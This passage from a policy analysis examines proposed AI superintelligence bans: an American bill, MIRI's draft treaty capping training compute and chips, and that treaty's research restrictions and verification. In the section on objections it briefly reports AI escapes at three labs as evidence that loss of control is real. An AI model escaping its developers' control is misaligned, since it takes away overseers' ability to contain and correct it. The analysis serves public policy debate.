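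If so, the pause would have little effect, because a company could not resume work on a model that was already illegal to possess. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and expressed hope for medical breakthroughs, but a general model that helps chemists find drugs can probably also write good code and invent a plausible lie. The department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by removing them. But it would be hard to remove a model's ability to speed up AI research without making it worse at programming.

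The word "possess" extends the ban to people who have never trained a model. Many capable models are free to download, and both a student with a copy on a laptop and an outside laboratory that tests models for safety possess one.

Under the British draft, a laboratory could legally automate its research by having someone approve its agents' plans. That would not work under the American bill, because the ban depends on what the system can do, not how anyone uses it. For the same reason, a company that bought an AI model to answer customers' emails could be breaking the law if the model could also do AI research.

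Defence lawyers could dispute the meaning of "greatly accelerate". In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If AI accounts for more than half of the increase, it alone has raised the rate of improvement by at least 50%. It is unclear whether a 50% increase would count as "great". But prosecutors might not need to show that it does, because the bill also covers automating research.

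### Whether the ban is too vague to enforce

American courts can strike down a criminal law for being too vague. The rule comes from the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking away anyone's liberty without due process of law. A criminal statute fails if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it has so few standards that police and prosecutors can enforce it arbitrarily.

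The Supreme Court applied the rule in *Johnson v. United States* in 2015. A federal law imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for violent felonies, including any crime that involved a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine how someone would ordinarily commit the crime, estimate the risk in that case, and decide whether it was serious enough. The Court held that this left too much to guesswork. It did not doubt the validity of most laws that ask a jury to judge the risk of a defendant's actual conduct.

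The precursor clause falls between the two. A jury would examine a real system, which helps the government, but it would have to decide whether some trait of that system "could lead to" a kind of machine that nobody has built. The word "could" sets no minimum probability, so the clause could cover a good memory or the ability to learn from mistakes. A court might strike that general phrase and keep the six listed traits, which give companies much better notice.

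Two holdings in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside*, a 1982 Supreme Court case about a shop that sold drug paraphernalia, make the bill easier to defend. The first is that business regulations can be less precise than other laws, partly because companies can ask the regulator what a rule means. A Department of Artificial Intelligence could publish tests for each trait and name the comparison group for "human" performance. The second is that a law is less vague if it punishes only people with a guilty state of mind. This would help less, because the bill's criminal penalties reach reckless violations as well as intentional ones, as Reason points out. American law usually treats people as reckless if they knowingly ignore a substantial risk, which an engineer can hardly do without some idea of what the risk is.

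A law can also be clear but far too broad. If the bill plainly bans every leading model, it gives fair notice, which weakens a vagueness challenge. But the practical objection gets stronger, because when every large developer is breaking the law, the government chooses which of them to prosecute. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned of a similar problem in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He said the proposal is naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people and would leave room for authoritarians to "play games with the rules".

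### Who gains from a pause with no end date

Because the pause ends when the department is ready, anyone who wants to shorten or lengthen it has a reason to interfere with the department. Companies that have borrowed heavily to build data centres need new models to pay for them, so they would want the department to open quickly. They could lobby for its budget and lend it engineers. A new regulator short of expertise would get most of its help from the companies it was about to regulate, and those companies would also want short, lenient rules, which take less time to write.

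A company that already has the best model on the market might welcome the pause. Its American rivals could not train a model large enough to overtake it, so it would keep its customers, as long as the precursor ban had not made its product illegal. Foreign developers would also gain from the delay, as would firms whose models fall below 10²⁵ operations.

Campaigners who want the pause to last forever would only have to stop the department from becoming "fully staffed". The Senate has to confirm the secretary and Congress has to fund the department, so a determined minority could delay staffing for a long time. Large agencies almost always have some vacancies, and on a strict reading one empty post might be enough to keep the pause in force. A president who disliked the pause could end it by filling the posts with friendly officials, issuing a few pages of rules and declaring the conditions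 met. The length of the pause would depend at least as much on who was president as on how dangerous the models were.

A deadline would not remove the problem. If the pause ended on a fixed date even if the rules weren't ready, developers would gain by delaying the rules, for example with lawsuits, whereas opponents of AI would gain from delay if the pause lasted until the rules were ready. Congress has to decide which group's delaying tactics would do less harm. The sponsors' choice makes sense if they think restarting without rules is much worse than a long wait.

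The department's officials would probably lean towards delay, because they would be publicly blamed for approving a model that caused a disaster, while patients would never find out that a model the officials held back would have helped to cure their disease.

Companies can't be sure how long the pause will last, and their estimate also affects whether they stay. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year to keep its research staff and idle chips, and could move its research abroad for $10 billion. If the department has a 50% chance of becoming ready in any given year, the expected wait is two years and costs $6 billion, so the company stays. If the chance is 20%, the expected wait is five years and costs $15 billion, so it leaves. Moving would be harder if the government also stopped the company from exporting its chips and models, and the bill does make export controls part of American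 policy.

Developers can also rush to finish models before a law takes effect. Suppose finishing a model early costs a company an extra $500 million, and selling it during a pause would be worth $5 billion. Rushing is worthwhile if the company thinks the bill has more than a 10% chance of becoming law in time. The company would probably save some of that time by cutting safety testing, so a bill meant to slow development could make it more dangerous for a while. OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, but it must have prepared the release well beforehand, so the timing is not evidence of rushing. Because President Trump opposes the bill, developers have had little reason to rush because of it.

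Congress cannot constitutionally punish people for training a model when that was legal, but it could remove most of the gain from rushing by forbidding them to keep or sell the model afterwards. The ban on possessing systems with precursor traits may already do this. A company that rushed to finish a powerful model would then have spent $500 million on something it had to give up.

### The objections and the sponsors' replies

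The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, opposed the bill the day it was announced. ITIF (2026) argued that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks are speculative, and that safety research should proceed alongside more capable systems. The escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta show that some loss of control is no longer speculative, though none of them came close to a catastrophe. ITIF's concern about lost benefits is stronger, since a pause of several years could delay useful medicines. Neither the sponsors' release nor ITIF's statement estimates how much people would lose.

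ITIF also argued that China would continue even if the United States stopped, so the bill would give Beijing an advantage while "doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". A pause in one country would not eliminate the risks, but it might reduce them, as in the example of the two developers.

Sanders replied that the two countries would have to cooperate, and pointed to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Los Angeles Times reported. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. But the comparison with Reagan partly supports the other side, because the United States did not disarm before negotiating. It began to deploy new missiles in Europe in 1983 and gave them up under the 1987 treaty in exchange for Soviet ones. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology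 industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call. He answered that no other industry gets to regulate itself with voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against relying on the companies' promises, but it does not answer the objection about China.

Marcus objected mainly to the ban's permanence. Marcus would accept a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting years, and has told the Senate that the country needs an AI agency. A permanent ban offers developers no reward for making superintelligence safe, because only another act of Congress could lift it. Marcus preferred a rule proposed by Anthony Aguirre, under which companies could build more powerful general systems after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that people could control those systems. A company would then have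 a reason to pay for safety research, but it would have just as good a reason to pay for experts who could persuade the authority.

Other groups that worry about superintelligence were cautious too. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping.

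Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer, described a ban as a positive change for the foreseeable future. A few endorsements do not show what most employees think, but they carry some weight because these people understand the technology and were asking Congress to ban work that their employers might otherwise pay them to do.

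### Prospects in the new Congress

Sanders and Casar said in September that the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won both houses, Common Dreams reported, and Democrats won both in November. The bill will expire when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The sponsors would therefore need many Republican votes or need Trump to change his mind.

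Not all Democrats support them either. In February, a Democratic congressman argued against Sanders's call to halt data centre construction, on the grounds that no regulation would stop AI and that slowing down would let China write the rules (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, 2026). There is more agreement on milder measures. In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). S. 2938, which has one sponsor from each party, is closer to these milder measures.

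In a later interview, released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which might attract some Republicans. It would avoid the argument over what counts as superintelligence and would not need a new cabinet department. It would still need to define recursive self-improvement, a term that, as Reason notes, the full bill uses only once and does not define. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to the full bill. If the skinny bill copies the full bill's trait about automating research, it will probably ban the same models.

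## A draft treaty that caps the compute used for training

A court applying the British or the American bill would have to decide what an AI system can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that mostly replaces that judgment with measuring the compute used in training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states that limits how much compute anyone may use to train a model. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

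The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would rarely need this definition, because the treaty presumes that a developer who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

### The limits and the models that exceed them

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer has to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors can approve only training methods on an agreed list. Runs below 10²² need no permission.

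The treaty sets a separate limit for models that already exist when it takes effect, because many are free to download and nobody can stop people from running them. Developers may not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train such a model further.

A training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap is cheap by the industry's standards, at about $1.1 million if each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, works at half its capacity and rents for $2 an hour. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and would fit under the cap. Two later models would exceed it: DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for free download in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest runs now use more than 100 times that amount.

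The limit on further training would also stop some fairly modest projects. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on adapting frontier models for national use, estimates that its larger model took 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than half the general cap but more than four times what the treaty allows for further training of an existing model.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but that is hard to predict before training. They set the cap below the level at which they expect danger from 2025 methods, because better methods could make less compute dangerous. They call their numbers guesses, and other advocates of a cap have proposed very different ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals to ban training above a fixed amount of compute. The thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the one in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute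 Governance* (2025) is 10²⁵. There is probably little evidence about which scale is dangerous, since people who agree on the policy differ by a factor of a thousand.

The lower threshold, 10²², was chosen for more practical reasons. Hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident, and models of that size have seemed harmless so far. The treaty's officials could also monitor training runs just above the threshold to see whether developers were getting more out of the same compute.

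### Why 16 chips

A cap on training is useless if people can train in secret, so the draft also limits how many chips anyone may keep outside a monitored facility. The limit is the equivalent of 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. The time they need for a training run is

*time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each × share of capacity used)*

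Chips spend much of their time idle until data arrives, so assuming they run at half of capacity is realistic, if slightly optimistic. At that rate, 10²² FLOP takes 10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. Reaching 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, just under four years. This assumes that the chips never stop and that the owner doesn't add more.

Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume training with 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes these twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and developers can train good models with them. Newer chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. The draft converts other chips into H100-equivalents by multiplying their speed by the number of bits in each number they process, so a cluster of newer chips exactly at the limit could perform four times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones.

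| Length of numbers | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 14.5 days | 4 years |
| 8-bit | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 4-bit, if developers could use it throughout | 3.7 days | 1 year |

Training at lower precision is faster, but it does not let a developer perform more operations under the cap. The draft requires a developer to count the operations it performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Without this rule, a developer could count each 8-bit operation as half an operation and do twice as much training. Lower precision therefore helps someone who is hiding 16 chips more than it helps a developer whose runs are under inspection.

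### Finding the chips and watching them

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and move it into a declared facility. It would then update its register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any of them. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Most owners of small clusters would have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

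An appendix to the draft has a different timetable, which puts the largest clusters first. The last column below uses the 8-bit assumption.

| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Deadline for finding it | Time it needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | Less than 1.2 days |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 1.2 to 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 12 to 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 117 days to 2 years |

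Each deadline falls at about when the smallest clusters in its row could finish a banned run, but the larger ones could finish much sooner. A secret cluster of 9,000 chips would need 31 hours, and the authorities would have ten days to find it. The two-year deadline for the smallest clusters also contradicts the 120 days in the treaty's main text.

Most owners would report their chips, and sales records would expose many who did not. A government that hides a cluster would be harder to catch. Satellites can pick out a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. They cite a program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a test sample and missed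 all four below that size. Four data centres are a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that roughly a million AI chips could be missing. Public sources can link 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20 million AI chips to an owner, and investigators could probably trace most of the others. A hidden cluster with 1% of the missing chips could reach the treaty's cap in 28 hours and 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of the largest runs of 2025, in about four months.

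New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Once the chips are in a declared facility, inspectors have to check that nobody is using them to train a banned model. They could install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this part of the system to work even if the cap falls, since inspectors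 know where the chips are.

The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. Koopmanschap and Barten report an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide big enough to hold 100 H100s, so inspectors could confirm a tip but not search for hidden chips at random.

A more serious weakness of the procedure is that either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Every challenge inspection needs the consent of the treaty's Executive Council, which decides by consensus and whose first members are those two countries. Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. A refusal would make the other side suspicious, and both countries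 would still have their spies and satellites.

### Thresholds already in law

Compute thresholds are already in force in Europe and California, but developers may cross them if they accept extra duties.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Training is illegal | No state has adopted it |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
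| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Duties to publish safety information and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", although its developer can argue otherwise. The developer's duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. A law passed in July 2026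 postponed other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also apply to models a company never releases. That could include a system like OpenAI's July prototype.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the two laws use the same threshold. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Neither law requires developers to get a regulator's permission before training a model. A 2025 executive order by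 President Trump calls for possible lawsuits against states over their AI laws, so the federal government could still challenge both laws.

The amendments also changed how New York identifies the large developers that have the heaviest duties. The original act used compute, and the new version uses revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Revenue is a sensible test of who can afford to comply, but it would be a poor basis for a ban, because a start-up with no sales can train a dangerous model.

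A 2023 executive order by President Biden also set a threshold, requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so models trained at a fixed cap get better each year. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A 10²⁴ run in the treaty's second year would then match a 3 × 10²⁴ run in its first, and a 10²⁴ run a year later would match a 9 × 10²⁴ run. After just over four years, a 10²⁴ run would match a 10²⁶ run from the first year.

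The newest review of the evidence, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), roughly supports tripling. It combines four estimates. One, 3.2 times a year with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8, is based on *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measured how fast the price of a given test score fell for freely downloadable models and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. That measures the cost of running models, not of training them. But another estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year.

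Other methods give much higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates sixfold a year, or ninefold among the most efficient models. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold (*The least understood driver of AI progress*). Ho's guess is higher partly because it includes training after the initial run, which most estimates leave out. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

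| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10²⁴ run is worth after three years, by today's standards | Years until it matches a 10²⁶ run of today |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 10²⁷ | 2.0 |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 |

MIRI's measure comes closest to showing what matters for a treaty, which is when a small training run can do what once took a large one. But it probably overstates how quickly that would happen under a treaty, because some efficient models learn from the output of larger ones, and a worldwide cap would prevent anyone from training new large models for them to copy.

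The lowest rate in the table comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which found that most of the measured gain came from a couple of changes that help large runs far more than small ones. The biggest was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The paper's results imply a gain of about 2.2 times a year at 10²³ FLOP, according to Ho, while the total gain over ten years at 10¹⁶ FLOP could be as little as twentyfold. This gives supporters of a cap some hope, because if it is right, part of what looks like better methods is really the effect of bigger runs, and progress would slow once a cap stopped runs from growing. The evidence is thin, though, because the paper extends the trend from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger.

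All these rates also depend on researchers continuing as they do now. The treaty would restrict research into more efficient training, and if that restriction worked, the cap would loosen more slowly.

### Gains that a training cap misses

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, can produce a capable model with little compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of a larger language model's performance and took 3% of the compute used to train the original. If a saving that large were possible for modern models, a developer could stay under 10²⁴ and copy much of what a 3 × 10²⁵ model can do. Many models suitable for copying are already free to download, and the treaty allows people to run them. Distillation spreads existing capabilities to more people, but it is less of a threat to the treaty's main purpose, because a model that only imitates another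 seldom surpasses it by much.

*Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the EU's threshold does not count the compute a finished model uses to produce answers, and that Biden's did not either. Developers can also do more training after the initial run without using more training compute overall. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on refining a smaller model. A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

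The treaty covers later training but mostly does not restrict the running of existing models. Scher and colleagues defended this in 2025 because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. That position is now hard to defend. METR estimated in November that AI was already responsible for most of the acceleration in Anthropic's models, which suggests that running a current model can advance AI research a good deal. Scher and colleagues write that once such models exist, a treaty has to control running models as well as training them, which would require more intrusive inspections. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore have to be stricter than the one they drafted.

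Another way around the rules is to spread training over many sites, each too small to require registration. At 8-bit precision, a site with 16 H100s can perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. Two sites could reach the cap in that time, and 200 could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, if they lost no time sending data to each other. In practice they would lose some, but methods that need less communication are improving. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that such training is harder to detect and shut down.

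The draft always prohibited this, since chips that work together over a network count as one cluster. But an inspector who found one small site might not be able to prove that it belonged to a network. In April 2026 MIRI added a second limit, which also requires a cluster to register if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, as much as 16 H100s. The A100, an older Nvidia chip, can have as much memory as an H100 but runs at about a third of the speed, so the original rule allowed about 50 of them at one site and the new one allows 16.

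MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. MIRI estimates that the project would need tens of thousands of sites, and some technician would surely report it. This argument is persuasive for a very large run, but a run slightly above 10²⁴ might need only a handful of sites and a few trusted people. The resulting model, though, would be no bigger than many that anyone can already download.

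### Staying just below the line

A threshold gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. Suppose complying with the EU's duties costs a company €5 million, and each 10% it cuts from a training run costs it €4 million in lost quality. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cut it by about 9% to avoid the duties. A company planning 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to cut the run in half, at a cost of €20 million, so it would comply. If many companies reasoned this way, unusually many models would fall just below 10²⁵ FLOP and few just above it.

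There seems to be no good public evidence that developers have trimmed their training compute to stay under a legal threshold. This would be hard to detect, because many companies do not publish their training compute and outsiders' estimates can easily be wrong by more than 9%. Developers do check their compute against thresholds. The *Thomson* report adds up the compute for each stage of training by the EU's method and concludes that the EU's stricter duties do not apply. But its larger model used less than 5% of the threshold, so the developer had no need to trim.

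A ban would change behaviour much more than a duty does. Every company that now trains above 10²⁴ would have to come down to the cap, and most would probably train as close to it as they could. They could no longer compete by buying more chips, so they would compete to get more from the same compute. The cap would therefore increase the reward for research into more efficient training, which would let companies build more capable models without exceeding the cap.

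Companies could also split their training into several runs. The draft's limits apply to a "training run", and its articles on definitions and training do not state whether successive runs on the same model count together. Ten rounds of further training at 9 × 10²² FLOP would each be under the 10²³ limit but total nine times that amount. Inspectors have to approve every run above 10²² FLOP and could refuse the second, but the rule would be clearer if it counted the runs together. California's law does this by counting later fine-tuning towards its threshold.

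### Whether the threshold should move

Some proposals would raise the thresholds and others would lower them, because the thresholds have different purposes. The EU's threshold is meant to identify the few most capable models. The compute used for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold but has no formula for automatic updates.

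A cap meant to prevent dangerous capabilities has to fall as training methods improve. Legislators could lower it by a set factor each year, but they would have to choose the factor without knowing how fast training efficiency grows. Suppose they cut the cap threefold a year and efficiency grows tenfold. After three years the cap would be about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, but a run of that size would match a 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP run using today's methods, so the cap would in effect have loosened 37-fold. If they cut it tenfold a year and efficiency grows only 2.2 times, they would ban runs weaker than GPT-3's.

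The draft relies on officials, rather than a formula, to decide when to lower the cap. They would test models trained in the monitored range and lower it if those models were getting too capable. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the cap immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A government that was getting valuable models under the existing cap would have a reason to refuse.

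Lowering the cap would also make it harder to enforce. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall at the same rate, or a secret training run could reach the cap sooner than it could under the draft. If the cap were cut to a third each year, the chip limit would drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those. Their treaty therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient.

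## Forbidding research itself, and checking that it has stopped

Officials can anticipate a steady threefold yearly gain in efficiency and lower the cap in response, but a single discovery could undermine the cap without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. After another discovery of that size, a training run at the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the old methods, which is more than OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B. The 16 H100s that anyone may keep unmonitored could match a 10²⁴ FLOP run using the old methods in just over three months instead of two years.

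A compute cap also works only if powerful AI keeps needing a lot of compute. People learn from far less data than today's models do, which Scher and colleagues take as a sign that much more efficient methods exist. An approach unlike today's neural networks might need so little compute that counting chips would be useless. Scher and colleagues call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea, but they propose it because they see no other way to keep the cap meaningful.

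### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify. This includes improvements in training general-purpose models that would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute required. It also includes methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips.

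A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into controlled and prohibited work. Controlled research could continue if the researchers' government monitored it and let the division review it. Governments would have to stop prohibited research. The article gives no test for telling the two apart, so the division would have to develop one. It could also propose changes to the definition of restricted research as methods change.

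Governments may not assist prohibited research either, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The list is long because a company in one country can hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and Scher and colleagues want all three governments to be responsible. The ban on teaching presumably applies to new results and not to existing textbooks, but the article sets no date separating them.

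The draft exempts research on specific applications as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. It encourages such work, for example on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

### Four projects near the boundary

A hospital team that trains a model to find tumours in scans is doing work that the exemption protects. But suppose the team has too few labelled scans and invents a way to train the model on a tenth as many. The method might work just as well on text. Similarly, the U-Net, which computer scientists in Freiburg designed in 2015 to outline cells in microscope images, later became a central part of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Article VIII would probably still allow the tumour model, but it might forbid a paper explaining how the team trained it.

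A second team wants to train language models with half the compute. Its project is restricted if halving counts as a dramatic reduction, which it probably does. Smaller gains are harder to classify. Nobody would call a 10% saving dramatic, but eleven in succession cut the compute to less than a third, a reduction the field achieves in a normal year. An official who judged each paper separately might approve them all, but refusing every small gain would ban much of the field. The division could limit the total gain allowed each year, but laboratories would then hurry to use up the allowance before their competitors did.

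Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers from the numbers inside it. Suppose a third team, looking for signs of deception, finds that a large part of a model does nothing useful, and that leaving it out cuts the cost of training by a third. The team was doing safety research, but the test in Article VIII is what research would lead to, and the team could not have known that beforehand. Safety work has improved models before. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human preferences, partly to make AI safer, and companies later used the approach to turn language models into popular chatbots.

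Article VIII exempts medical diagnosis by name but does not mention interpretability. The omission is strange because Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after safety researchers had a years-long record of success. The division could let interpretability continue under supervision by classifying it as controlled research. Writing that classification into the treaty would be safer than leaving it to officials who might be blamed if a safety paper proved useful for something else.

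The fourth project, a chip that trains models with half the electricity, is the easiest to classify because Article VIII restricts the design of more efficient AI chips. A data centre full of such chips would also draw less power, making it easier to hide. The designers could not claim the exemption on the grounds that hospitals would use the chip, because it could train any model. A chip for phones or games is harder to classify. Today's AI chips are easy to recognise by their large, fast memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, but Scher and colleagues would consider extending the restrictions to consumer hardware if it became good at training.

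### How inspectors could look for forbidden research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance with a research ban, from rewards for whistle-blowers to sting operations. Scher is the lead author of the draft treaty and has good reason to want the checks to work, but remains uncertain how easy verification would be.

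Researchers usually need chips to test whether a machine learning idea works, but they may not need many. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The treaty would let anyone keep twice that many without registering them, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Inspectors are more likely to notice later stages of the work, when a group trying to advance the frontier needs a bigger cluster because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones.

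Inspectors could therefore look for the results of forbidden research when someone tries to use them. They would review the code for training runs on monitored clusters, mostly using software, to find methods unknown before the ban. A relevant new method would be evidence of a violation, and refusing the run would deprive the researchers of much of the benefit. But this check cannot stop a project with its own secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

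The treaty's drafters also hope to keep track of the experts. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six leading models and got 2,708, and estimated the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000. The head of an Amazon laboratory thought that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a giant computing budget to build a frontier model, while tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number who matter.

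If each team of inspectors can do 200 interviews a year, interviewing 20,000 researchers twice a year would take 200 teams, which a well-funded treaty organisation could afford. Interviewing the roughly one million employees of the main chip companies just as often would take another 10,000 teams. Scher and colleagues suggest that it would be cheaper to monitor those companies as organisations.

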